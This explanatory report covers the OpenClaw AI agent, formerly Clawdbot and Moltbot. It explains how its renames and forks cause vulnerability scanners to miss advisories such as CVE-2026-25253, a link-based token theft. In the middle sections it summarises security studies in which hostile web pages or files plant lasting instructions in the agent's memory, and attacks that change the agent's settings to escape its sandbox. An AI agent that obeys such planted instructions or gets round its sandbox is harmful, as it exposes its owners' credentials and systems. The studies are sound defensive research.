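CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in the browser app that owners use to control the agent. The app accepted a gateway address from a web link, immediately connected to it and sent the owner's access token. An attacker who persuaded the owner to click such a link received the token and could use it to change the agent's settings and run commands on the computer.

OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains that the attack worked even if the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. The flaw has a severity rating of 8.8 out of 10. From version 2026.1.29, the app asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address.

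MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, published the record two days after the project became OpenClaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists OpenClaw as both vendor and product, but gives the purl as `pkg:npm/clawdbot`. The purl is correct because people had installed the affected versions from npm under that name. The description mentions all three names, so a search for any of them will find the record.

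The databases that scanners use each list the vulnerability under only one name. The GitHub advisory, as OSV distributes it, lists only the npm package `clawdbot`. NVD's entry, which GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-25253* (2026) republishes, has only the CPE for `openclaw:openclaw`. NVD last changed that entry on 13 February, so scanners that depend on its CPEs may have had nothing to match for up to twelve days.

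The table compares these two sources with an old package, a new package and source code downloaded from GitHub. The download has two rows because an inventory may list it under its old or current address.

| Inventory entry | Affected? | GitHub advisory, by purl | NVD entry, by CPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old package, `pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24-3` | Yes | Found | Missed |
| New package, `pkg:npm/openclaw@2026.1.30` | No | No alert, because the name differs | No alert, because the version is newer than the fix |
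| Source copy of 2026.1.24, as `pkg:github/openclaw/openclaw` | Yes | Missed | Found, if the scanner converts purls to CPEs |
| The same copy, as `pkg:github/clawdbot/clawdbot` | Yes | Missed | Missed |

Converting purls to CPEs doesn't help with the old package. GCVE's entry for OpenClaw links the CPE to `pkg:npm/openclaw` and `pkg:github/openclaw/openclaw`, in a mapping last updated in July 2026. It doesn't link to `pkg:npm/clawdbot`, although the entry's title includes "previously Clawdbot". A scanner that uses only the mapping would miss the connection that a person would make from reading the title.

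Some scanners also read `package.json`, the file in which a JavaScript project records its name and version. In a source copy from January, that file would probably still list the name `clawdbot`, so the scanner could find the GitHub advisory. But the code from just after the second rename also contains a small package (numbered 2026.1.27-beta.1 by OpenClaw) that only forwards the `moltbot` command to `openclaw`. If a company sets its scanner to treat Moltbot as another name for the agent, the scanner may report the flaw in that forwarding package.

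Other package collections add more names. AUR's *Package Details* (2026) shows a `clawdbot` package for Arch Linux that a user submitted late on 27 January, hours after the project was renamed Moltbot. It has no maintainer, still points to the old GitHub address and gives the version as 2026.1.24.3, with a full stop instead of the hyphen. A purl includes the registry, so an advisory about the npm package wouldn't match this one even though they share a name.

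### No fix under the old package name

The project apparently never published version 2026.1.29 as `clawdbot`. Sonatype (2026), a company that sells software supply chain tools, lists 39 affected versions of the old package. Snyk, another security company, counted 37 versions in total about four months after the last release. Both lists end with 2026.1.24 and the fixes to it, which Snyk dates to 25 January.

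The gap exists because 2026.1.29 was also the first full release under the new package name. Someone who ran `npm update` for `clawdbot` would have stayed on a vulnerable version, with no sign that a newer one existed. The new package's version history doesn't go back far enough to fill the gap. Snyk lists a different licence for versions of `openclaw` before 2026.1.29-beta.1, so those were probably placeholders that reserved the name.

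Vulnerability databases give users of the old package poor advice. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) recommends upgrading `clawdbot` to 2026.1.29 or later, but no such version of that package exists. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting clawdbot package, versions* (2026) correctly marks every version as affected, but describes the fix as "not yet published", although the project had already published it under the new name. GitLab's page for CVE-2026-26317 still listed no solution in May, even though it linked to OpenClaw's release 2026.2.14.

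The right fix is to uninstall `clawdbot` and install `openclaw`. Installing the new package doesn't remove the old one, because npm treats them as unrelated. ClawDocs' unofficial *Migration Guide* lists different names for the background services too, `clawdbot-gateway` and `openclaw-gateway`. A half-finished migration can therefore leave the vulnerable agent installed, and perhaps still running, beside the new one.

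General measures of a package's health don't reveal the problem. Snyk rated the maintenance of `clawdbot` "Sustainable", partly because the package had a release within the past year. Snyk also showed an average of 13,978 downloads a week over twelve months. That average may mostly reflect the weeks when Clawdbot was the current name, and it doesn't show how many people still install the package.

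One more release of `clawdbot` that made it a pointer to `openclaw` would have prevented most of this. People who update automatically would have received the fix, and GitLab's advice to upgrade would have worked.

### Names in Gamblin's tracker

*OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the security engineer Jerry Gamblin used OpenClaw itself to build a tracker of the agent's flaws. The tracker collects CVE records and GitHub advisories every hour. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* also compares the names in each CVE record. In the copy dated 11 March 2026, the comparison covers 81 records, although a heading elsewhere on the page gives the number as 11.

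Five of the 81 have "clawdbot" in a field that software reads:

| CVE record | Vendor | Product | purl |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24763 | `clawdbot` | `clawdbot` | None |
| CVE-2026-24764 | `clawdbot` | `clawdbot` | None |
| CVE-2026-25253 | `OpenClaw` | `OpenClaw` | `pkg:npm/clawdbot` |
| CVE-2026-26317 | `openclaw` | `clawdbot` | None |
| CVE-2026-26328 | `openclaw` | `clawdbot` | None |

A search for the vendor `clawdbot` finds two of these records, a search for the product finds four, and a search for the purl finds only CVE-2026-25253. No record has "moltbot" in any of these fields.

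Five of the 81 records have this problem, but many of the others are worse for someone with an old copy. Forty-five have the purl `pkg:npm/openclaw`, which looks right because it uses the current name. At least five of those list affected versions that existed only under the name `clawdbot`. CVE-2026-28456, for example, affects versions from 2026.1.5 up to, but not including, 2026.2.14. Version 2026.1.5 is on Sonatype's list for the old package, but a scanner that compares purls wouldn't match that package to the CVE.

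Many other records give no starting version, only a limit such as "before 2026.2.14", so some of those flaws probably affect Clawdbot too. Snyk's page for `clawdbot` listed only two flaws. An abandoned package can look safer than the current one because people file new advisories under the new name.

The CVE record format has a field for a purl, but 33 of the 81 records lack one. Whether a record has a purl seems to depend on who wrote it. All 46 records published on 5 March include one, compared with two of the 35 from other days. According to GCVE, the vulnerability research company VulnCheck wrote at least one of the 5 March records.

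A purl can also point to the wrong package. The CVE record for the Nextcloud Talk add-on gives `pkg:npm/openclaw-nextcloud-talk`. But the project had moved its add-ons to the `@openclaw` namespace in version 2026.1.29, so the real package is more likely `@openclaw/nextcloud-talk`. If so, the purl matches nothing that users have installed from the project.

Some databases make it easier to detect flaws in old copies. The CVE record for CVE-2026-28452 has the purl `pkg:npm/openclaw`, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-28452* (2026) lists the flaw under `clawdbot`, so a scanner can find the old package. Some CVE records also still use the old product name. RadicalNotion.AI's *openclaw clawdbot Vulnerabilities* counts ten with the vendor `openclaw` and the product `clawdbot`, up from two in the March tracker.

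Modified copies are even easier to miss. Snyk's *clawdbot-cn@2026.1.25* lists no known vulnerabilities for a Chinese edition of Clawdbot, but one of the edition's version numbers, 2026.1.24-cn.2, suggests that it contains the same vulnerable code as the original.

The best solution would be for maintainers to list both packages in each advisory, each with its own version range. For a flaw fixed in 2026.2.14, the `clawdbot` entry would cover every affected version and include a note that users must change packages, while the `openclaw` entry would cover versions before 2026.2.14. GitHub's advisory form accepts more than one package, so this takes a maintainer only a minute or two.

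### Advisories without CVE numbers

Even when every name is right, a scanner can also miss a flaw because the flaw has no CVE number. OpenClaw's maintainers can publish a GitHub security advisory (GHSA) themselves, but a CVE number has to come from an authorised organisation. By 10 March 2026 the project had published 255 advisories, according to Gooding, and many had no CVE number. Many companies' scanners and compliance systems rely on CVE numbers and may ignore advisories without them.

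VulnCheck, which is authorised to assign the numbers, tried to claim 170 of these advisories at once through DIBS, an informal procedure in which an organisation announces that it will examine a flaw and may give it a number. VulnCheck said customers had asked about the flaws, so it had a commercial interest as well as a public one. It had also contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

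MITRE refused the request. It argued that DIBS is for a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that a large number of advisories from one supplier doesn't justify claiming them all. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

Josh Bressers, vice president of security at the software security company Anchore, thought MITRE was being needlessly strict with someone who had offered to do the work. He pointed out that many organisations still ignore any flaw without a CVE number. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, asked why a documented GHSA needed a second number, and wanted people to treat several sources as equals. Leonardo Lanzi, head of the Italian incident response team GARR-CERT, added that depending on one archive creates a single point of failure.

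Bressers agreed that companies should eventually use other identifiers too, and said the more mature security teams already do. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do until then. Dulaunoy's approach works for a team whose scanner reads GitHub's advisories, but a company that filters its reports by CVE number gets no warning from even a well-documented GHSA.

MITRE also had a practical reason to want each flaw checked, since assigning CVE numbers to a long list without examining it could have given one flaw two numbers. Gamblin's tracker contains at least two advisories marked as duplicates, including the one for CVE-2026-25253.

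Some of the advisories later received CVE numbers. The March tracker lists GHSA-v6x2-2qvm-6gv8, a minor flaw in how OpenClaw handled an access token, without a CVE number. GCVE now lists it as CVE-2026-32897, in a record by VulnCheck. Germany's federal security office published a notice about several other OpenClaw flaws at the end of March. The revision history in CIRCL (2026) shows that the office added CVE numbers a day later and another in April. A company that waited for the numbers would have started work later than one that followed the advisories.

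A scanner can miss a vulnerability that has a CVE number if the record uses the wrong package name. CVE-2026-25253 had a number from the start, but a scanner using NVD's data could still miss the old package. GHSA-chm2-m3w2-wcxm had no CVE number in March, but Sonatype's customers could still find the flaw because Sonatype gave it a number of its own and listed the affected `clawdbot` versions.

GitHub's review process causes another gap, because unreviewed advisories don't trigger Dependabot, the GitHub service that warns developers about vulnerable packages. Gooding cites a 2024 investigation at the University of California, Irvine, which found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories in GitHub's database and fewer than six reviews a day. At that rate, GitHub would need about 95 years to clear the queue. A 2026 study led by researchers at Brazil's Fluminense Federal University found that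 GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories.

GitHub imports its unreviewed advisories mostly from NVD, so they usually have a CVE number already, and these figures don't measure how many flaws lack one. The advisories lack a package name that GitHub has checked, which is closer to OpenClaw's naming problem. Neither figure shows how often a rename was the cause.

About 45 of OpenClaw's advisories had not reached GitHub's main database by 11 March. They appeared only on the project's own security page, so a scanner that downloads the main database wouldn't find them. The total of 255 counts advisories, not unpatched flaws. Gamblin added the fixed versions to his tracker after researchers warned that people could confuse the two.

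### Recording former names and testing the scanner

An inventory should keep the name under which each copy was installed and add the other names beside it. An entry for an old copy of OpenClaw could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Installed package | `pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24-3` |
| Current package | `pkg:npm/openclaw` |
| CPE | `openclaw:openclaw` |
| Other former names | Moltbot, Clawdis, Warelay |
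| Last version under the old package name | 2026.1.24 and its repairs |
| First full release under the new package name | 2026.1.29 |
| Version numbering | Continued after the rename |
| How to update | Uninstall `clawdbot`, then install `openclaw` |

The earliest names come from the README history that Willison published. They are useful for searching old records but shouldn't go into the scanner's package list unless the project published packages under them.

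1. Record the installed identifier exactly. Keep the registry, the namespace and any hyphen in the version. Don't replace `clawdbot` with `openclaw` to tidy the list, because the GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-25253 would then no longer match.

2. Add the current name in a form the scanner can use. SPDX, a common inventory format, allows several purls for one package. CycloneDX, another format, has room for only one purl per component, so the others have to go into a custom field that the scanner may ignore. In that case, run a second scan with the current name and the old version number.

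3. Check an old copy against advisories for the new name, but don't do the reverse automatically. Snyk marks every version of `clawdbot` as affected by CVE-2026-25253. If a scanner applied that entry to `openclaw`, it would report the flaw in every later release, including those that fixed it. Comparing versions across the two names is safe here only because the project continued its numbering. If a product restarts at 1.0 after a rename, someone has to work out which old versions correspond to which new ones.

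4. Read from more than one database and keep results that have no CVE number. At a minimum, use GitHub's advisories and NVD. For a manual search, Gamblin's tracker recommends `openclaw`, `clawdbot`, `moltbot` and `clawhub`, along with the two npm purls.

5. Test the scanner with entries whose correct results are known. Most scanners accept an inventory file, so nobody has to install a vulnerable agent. In the last row of the table, `%40` is how a purl writes the @ sign.

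| Test entry | Check for | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24-3` | CVE-2026-25253 | Affected | The scanner uses only CPEs |
| `pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24-3` | CVE-2026-28456 | Affected | It doesn't connect the old name with the new one |
| `pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24` | CVE-2026-26317 | Affected | It treats 2026.1.24 as newer than 2026.1.24-3 |
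| `pkg:npm/openclaw@2026.1.30` | CVE-2026-25253 | Not affected | It applies advisories for the old package to the new one |
| `pkg:npm/%40shadanai/openclaw@2026.5.16` | MAL-2026-4441 | Malicious package | It ignores the namespace |

If a scanner drops the `@shadanai` namespace from the malicious package in the last row, the package looks like a recent version of OpenClaw, and the scanner doesn't show OSV's malware warning for the full name.

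6. Test on a real computer too. Install the old package on an isolated machine without starting the agent, scan the machine, and then install the new package beside it and scan again. The second report should still include the old copy. Repeat the test with a source copy, which the scanner may not notice at all because npm has no record of it.

7. Correct the advice before passing a report on. An employee who reads "upgrade to 2026.1.29" will try to update `clawdbot`, find no newer version and may conclude that the scanner is wrong. The ticket should give the uninstall and install commands, and it should stay open until a new scan no longer finds the old package.

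8. Report errors to the databases. GitLab and OSV have links for suggesting corrections, and GCVE accepts proposed edits to its CPE entries. Asking GCVE to link `pkg:npm/clawdbot` to OpenClaw's CPE would be a good start, since it could help every scanner that uses the mapping.

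## Working out what a fork inherits

Whether a flaw in OpenClaw also affects NanoClaw or IronClaw depends on how each is related to OpenClaw. A list of OpenClaw's former names helps a scanner find old copies of OpenClaw, but it doesn't show these relationships. A true fork starts with its parent's code and flaws. A rewrite does a similar job with new code. Some products run a copy of OpenClaw inside their own packaging, and others have only a similar name.

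### Tests of descent

The best test is shared commit history. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it, so two repositories that contain the same commit also share all the history before it. If both are on one computer, `git merge-base` prints the latest commit they share. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) dates OpenClaw's first commit to 24 November 2025 and IronClaw's to 2 February 2026. A fork that had kept OpenClaw's history would have the same first commit, so IronClaw isn't such a fork.

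A missing history proves less, because anyone can copy the files into an empty repository. GitHub's fork count isn't much help either, because it includes every personal copy. Palo Alto Networks reported more than 11,500 forks of OpenClaw after about a week, most of which presumably never became separate products. NanoClaw had about 12,600 forks and 28,000 stars in April, a ratio that Li and colleagues call anomalous. The ratio is probably so high because NanoClaw's instructions told users to start by forking the repository.

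Code similarity can expose a copy even when its version history is missing. Identical functions, unusual error messages or the same spelling mistakes are good signs of copying. A general similarity score is weaker evidence, because programs that do similar jobs get moderate scores even when none descends from another. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) reports an average semantic similarity of 0.48 between OpenClaw and a set of other agent projects, which averaged 0.53 among themselves.

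Common protocols and add-ons are even weaker evidence of shared code. Two agents can read the same skills without sharing any code, just as two word processors can open the same document. IronClaw's code documentation describes a skills system that uses OpenClaw's `SKILL.md` format. ZeroClaw Labs is drafting common standards for "Claws", which would make unrelated agents look more alike from outside.

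### OpenClaw and four similar agents

None of the four agents below appears to be a true fork of OpenClaw. According to Li and colleagues, the most prominent early derivatives were written from scratch rather than copied and modified.

| Agent | Language | Evidence about its code | Access to skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | The original | ClawHub |
| NanoClaw | TypeScript | A much smaller codebase, which Li and colleagues class as a fresh implementation | Can install ClawHub skills |
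| ZeroClaw | Rust | A rewrite in another language | Its own registry, and can install ClawHub skills |
| IronClaw | Rust | Its developers call it a reimplementation "inspired by OpenClaw" | Uses OpenClaw's skill format |
| CoPaw, now QwenPaw | Python | Built on AgentScope, a different agent framework | Imports from ClawHub and several other directories |

NanoClaw is the least certain case because it is written in the same programming language as OpenClaw, so its developers could have copied parts of OpenClaw's code. A company that needs to be sure would need to compare the two codebases.

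Sources disagree about how CoPaw relates to OpenClaw. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that CoPaw "extends OpenClaw", but AgentScope's *QwenPaw vs OpenClaw* lists a different language, framework and memory system for each. AgentScope is the better source on how its own product works, so "extends" probably refers to OpenClaw's idea rather than its code. CoPaw has also been renamed QwenPaw, which AgentScope's *QwenPaw v1.1.0* attributes to a closer connection with the Qwen family of models. An administrator searching product names for "Claw" would find neither CoPaw nor QwenPaw.

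### What carries over

| Relation to OpenClaw | Flaws | Fixes | Default settings | Trust in the maintainers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fork | Everything in the code on the day of the copy | Only those somebody merges | The same until somebody edits them | Doesn't carry over | Usually work |
| Product that runs OpenClaw inside | Those of the version inside, unless the packaging blocks them | Arrive when the vendor updates that version | The vendor may change them | Users depend on both teams | Usually work |
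| Rewrite | Design weaknesses may carry over, and coding errors usually don't | Its developers have to write their own | Its own | Doesn't carry over | Work if it reads the same format |
| Similar name only | None that the name can show | None | Its own | Doesn't carry over | Need checking |

ZeroClaw shows why trust in a fork has to be assessed separately from the code it inherits. On 19 February 2026, ZeroClaw Labs warned that a fork at `openagen/zeroclaw` and the domains `zeroclaw.org` and `zeroclaw.net` were impersonating the project. The official website did not go live until two days later. The fork may have contained mostly genuine code, but its owners decided what went into the next version.

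Access to the same skills can matter more than shared code. A malicious skill can trick a user into installing a password stealer without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw. The same skill could work in a rewrite of OpenClaw if the agent can read the instructions and the user follows them.

### Security tests on OpenClaw and its derivatives

Several 2026 studies ran the same attacks on OpenClaw and related agents. They tested kinds of attack, such as password theft, rather than checking each of OpenClaw's published advisories.

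Pirch and colleagues tested four agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot (a small Python agent) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper around an unmodified OpenClaw). They installed each on its own virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean state before every test and monitored it for the attack's effect. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacked the feature they needed.

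Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person allowed to message the agent could read another user's data, and in the other, they could make it message strangers. IronClaw and Nanobot have their own code, so copied code can't explain why the attacks worked on them too. But all four agents share a design in which one language model handles everybody's data with few barriers between users. An advisory about a design weakness is therefore a reason to test the rewrites too.

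*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 205 test cases to compare OpenClaw with five products built on it. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on MaxClaw, 19% on OpenClaw, 30% on ArkClaw, 41% on KimiClaw, 50% on AutoClaw and 55% on QClaw. These rates aren't a fair ranking of the products, since many of them ran on different language models.

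One comparison did use the same model, Kimi-K2.5. Attempts to spread to other computers on the network succeeded 8% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on KimiClaw. KimiClaw also has a filter that refuses messages containing certain sensitive words, but this added protection didn't make it safer overall. The percentages look like one success in twelve attempts and eight in twelve, which is a small sample to support such a large difference.

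The benefit of extra protection also depends on the model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 406 tasks run on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a slimmed-down variant with added defences. The researchers planted marked passwords on each system and checked whether these turned up anywhere they shouldn't. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was about 22% on every platform, so SeClaw offered almost no extra protection. Part of SeClaw's advantage came from removing features, including the one that loads plugins bundled with skills.

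*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, separates two stages of an attack. The first stage tests whether a hostile web page or file can get a lasting instruction into the agent's memory, settings or skills. The second starts with that instruction already there and tests whether the agent acts on it. The table averages the results across models.

| Agent | First stage succeeded | Second stage succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
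|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 73–79% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 54–74% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 61–72% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 50–53% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenClaw, because the researchers selected cases that had worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attacks designed around ZeroClaw might have succeeded more often against it. NemoClaw's average also leaves out Gemini, which the researchers couldn't get to work with it. Still, SeClaw's lead is large, and it came with a clear loss of usefulness.

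Zhang and colleagues studied the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent to check email and other sources. What the agent reads in the background enters the same session as the user's conversation, so false information the user has never seen can influence later answers. They argue that the whole Claw family shares this weakness, but they tested only OpenClaw's version of 24 January, when it was still called Clawdbot. IronClaw also has a heartbeat, but whether it has the weakness depends on how it separates background work from conversations, which would need testing.

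### AutoGen and AG2

After a split, either side may end up with the old package names. Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building agents, split in November 2024. Two of its creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, continued the existing code as AG2. Microsoft kept the original repository and the AutoGen name, and redesigned the software for version 0.4. Each side could reasonably call its project the continuation of AutoGen.

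AG2 controlled the PyPI names `autogen` and `pyautogen`, and used both as aliases for its package, `ag2`. Microsoft told users it no longer had administrator access to `pyautogen` and directed them to `autogen-agentchat`. Anyone who ran the old command `pip install pyautogen` after the split therefore received AG2's software. Programs still imported it as `autogen`, so the change of supplier was easy to miss.

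Microsoft later regained `pyautogen` and turned it into a pointer to `autogen-agentchat`. So the same command has installed the original AutoGen, then AG2, then Microsoft's redesigned version. To tell whether an AutoGen advisory applies, a company needs to know which package and version it installed, and when. A supplier approval that says only "AutoGen" could cover software from either Microsoft or AG2.

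### Late fixes and unclaimed extensions in VS Code forks

Code editors show most clearly how forks inherit problems. Cursor and Windsurf are both forks of Microsoft's VS Code, which contains Electron, which contains the Chromium browser. A Chromium fix has to pass through Electron and VS Code before it reaches Cursor and Windsurf users.

In October 2025 OX Security reported that the current versions of Cursor and Windsurf contained a Chromium release with at least 94 known vulnerabilities that Chromium's developers had already fixed. Its researchers used one of them to crash Cursor, which showed that it could be triggered through the editor, but not that an attacker could exploit all 94 that way. Cursor replied that its security programme didn't cover crashes users cause themselves, and Windsurf didn't respond.

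The second problem arose because VS Code's forks copied its list of extensions to recommend for particular files and programs. Microsoft's terms reserve its extension marketplace for its own products, so the forks use another one, Open VSX. Some of the recommended extensions didn't exist there, and nobody had registered their publishers' names. An attacker could have registered one of those names and published a malicious extension under the name of the missing one, and the editor itself would have recommended it.

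Koi found this problem in Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity, and registered several of the names with harmless placeholders. More than 500 people installed the one for the PostgreSQL database, although it did nothing. Cursor fixed the problem on 1 December 2025, and Google removed 13 recommendations later that month. Windsurf had not replied when Koi published its findings in January 2026. Anyone who forks an agent should check each skill, package and download address in the copied code against the registry that the fork will use.

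### The case for forks and rewrites

Some developers start a separate project because they consider the original unsafe. NanoClaw's creator, Gavriel Cohen, wrote that he "wouldn't have been able to sleep" after giving OpenClaw access to his life, because he didn't understand its code. NanoCo, which now maintains NanoClaw, counts about 29,300 lines of code in NanoClaw and 434,453 in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues had described NanoClaw as 700 lines long. A smaller program is easier to check, but this advantage shrinks as the project grows.

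NanoClaw runs each active session in its own container, which can access only the files the user has shared with it. By default, a separate program adds API keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. NEAR AI's *IronClaw* describes handling keys in a similar way and running untrusted tools in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited permissions. OpenClaw can also run in a sandbox, but Pirch and colleagues found that it doesn't by default.

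These protections can fail. IronClaw blocked four of the five attacks that Pirch and colleagues used to test sandboxing, but the fifth changed its settings. Even so, a company that bans every agent with "Claw" in its name could block the safer options along with OpenClaw. Employees who want an agent may then install one with a name that doesn't include "Claw".

### Deciding whether an advisory or ban applies

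The procedure below uses CVE-2026-25253 as an example, the browser app flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.1.29. A malicious link passed the attacker's address in a value called `gatewayUrl`, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

1. Write down the reason for the advisory or ban. This advisory concerns one mistake in a browser app, so it applies to software with the same mistake. A ban may have a broader reason. If a company banned OpenClaw because it can reach every file on a computer, the ban should cover any agent with that access, including rewrites. If the reason was malicious skills, it should cover agents that install from ClawHub. A ban based on distrust of the maintainers covers whatever they control, and a fork needs its own review.

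2. Establish the relationship. Look for shared commits, then for copied code. For a commercial product, ask the vendor which version of OpenClaw it contains. KimiClaw, for example, can run OpenClaw in the cloud or connect to a copy that the user already has, so two customers may have different versions.

3. Find the fix. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 OpenClaw advisories and looked up the commit that fixed each one, but couldn't recover it for 130 of them. In those cases, somebody has to compare the last affected version with the first fixed one.

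4. Look for the fix in the fork's code. If the fork merged OpenClaw's commit, its history contains the same identifier. If the developers copied the change by hand, the identifier will differ, so search the code for `gatewayUrl` and check whether the app asks before connecting. Don't rely on the version number, because a fork can number its releases however it likes.

5. Test the behaviour on an isolated computer. Set up a harmless server, give the agent a worthless token and open a link that names the server as the gateway. The fork is affected if the token arrives before the app asks for confirmation. A rewrite may use another name for the value, so first find out how its browser app chooses an address.

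6. Check for related flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a large family of ways around OpenClaw's command allowlist, all with the same root cause. A fork that copies one of those fixes may still have the others.

| Software | What to check | Decision on CVE-2026-25253 |
|---|---|---|
| Fork of OpenClaw's code from before the fix | Whether it merged or copied the fix | Treat it as affected until somebody finds the fix |
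| NemoClaw | The OpenClaw version inside | Probably unaffected, since the project began in March, after the fix |
| KimiClaw connected to a user's own OpenClaw | The version of that OpenClaw | Affected if it is older than 2026.1.29 |
| IronClaw | How its own browser app chooses an address | The advisory doesn't apply, but test for the same mistake |
| NanoClaw | Whether the user has added a browser app | Probably unaffected, since it works through chat apps and needs no dashboard |
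| QwenPaw | How its browser console connects | The advisory doesn't apply, but test for the same mistake |

7. Record the decision with the commit or version that somebody checked. A fork can merge more of OpenClaw's code later, and a vendor can replace the version inside its product, so repeat the check after a major update. If the fork is affected, report the flaw to its own maintainers and ask them to publish an advisory under the fork's package name. Otherwise its users' scanners will probably miss the flaw.

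## Recording incidents and assigning responsibility after a name change

An incident record describes harm that happened or nearly happened, whereas a vulnerability record describes a software flaw that may never hurt anyone. An incident record therefore also has to identify who was running the software and when. People use incident records to find out whether a product has caused harm before and who should be held responsible. If the product has changed its name, they may find only part of its history.

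### What an incident record has to identify

*AI Incidents* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2025) describes what a mandatory incident report should contain and recommends the same contents for voluntary reports. For an agent, a record needs at least the six facts in the table. The example is a case that MITRE (2026) dates to 25 January, two days before OpenClaw's first rename. A security researcher found hundreds of the agent's control pages open to the internet. He could read credentials from the agent's settings, and he gained full administrator rights inside its container by chatting with it.

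| Fact | Why a reader needs it | Entry for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Product | To find other incidents with the same software | Clawdbot at the time, now OpenClaw |
| Version | To work out which copies had the problem | Varied between installations |
| Underlying model | To tell the agent's faults from the model's | Each owner's choice |
| Developer | To know who could fix the software | Peter Steinberger and other contributors |
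| Operator | To know who chose the settings and was running it | The owners of the exposed installations |
| Date | To know which name and version were current | 25 January 2026 |

A rename can split the record of one product's incidents across different names. Beardslee (2026) had to tell readers in *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* that Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw "are not three separate malware families". An analyst who took them for three products would find a few incidents under each name and might not notice the same weakness recurring.

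A name change can also cause people to confuse two products. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, took its name from Moltbot (now called OpenClaw) but is a separate service. The AI Incident Database's *Moltbook* page lists an incident from 31 January in which researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in an exposed database. Filing that incident under Moltbot would wrongly attribute the leak to OpenClaw, which did not run the database.

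If a company puts an existing name on different software, as SpaceX did when it renamed Cursor as Grok Build, the two products' histories can merge even when nobody confuses the spelling. A product that keeps its name can also change a great deal. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

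### OpenClaw's names in four databases

Four public collections have records about OpenClaw. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, and the OECD's monitor tracks AI incidents in the news. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and AVID catalogues their vulnerabilities. The table shows, for some of these records, which of the three names a text search could find.

| Record | Date | OpenClaw | Clawdbot | Moltbot |
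|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, page for OpenClaw | Copy of 25 November 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| OECD monitor, titles and summaries of four entries | 30 January to 28 February 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| ATLAS, case AML.CS0048 | Event of 25 January 2026 | In the description | In the title | Not in the title |
| AVID-2026-R0216 | 4 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AVID-2026-R0217 | 1 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

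A search for "Moltbot" could easily find only the last record. Few incidents happened under that short-lived name, but anyone still running Moltbot also needs to search for "OpenClaw" to learn what has gone wrong with the agent.

The AI Incident Database has the clearest rules on names. Editors choose one main name for each company, person or product and treat former names as aliases. Before creating a new entry, they should search for abbreviations, former names, translations and spelling variants. If two entries describe the same entity, an editor picks one to keep. The software then moves the duplicate's references to the kept entry, deletes the duplicate and redirects its old address.

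Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. The merge tool suggests pairs with similar names, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors never to rely on the similarity score alone. For example, a tool that compares spelling would probably suggest Moltbot and Moltbook before Clawdbot and OpenClaw. Automatic matching isn't ready to replace the editors. In a post about its experiments, the AI Incident Database reported that labelling groups of related names by hand was slow and that its text-matching methods needed better tuning.

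The rules don't guarantee consistent records. The database's page for OpenClaw lists OpenClaw as the developer in two incidents, the matplotlib case described below and a campaign of malicious skills. It lists Peter Steinberger as the developer in two other incidents involving the agent, so a count of incidents by the developer "OpenClaw" misses them. One of these is a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems, in which suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used OpenClaw and Hermes Agent to steal more than 2,564 personnel records.

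Under the October guide, editors should enter a product in the field for implicated systems and its maker in the developer field. Correcting old records that mix the two is a high priority. Until that is done, the list of implicated systems is better for counting incidents because it includes all four. Corrections and merges can change a product's total without any new incident, so researchers should record the date of the copy they used.

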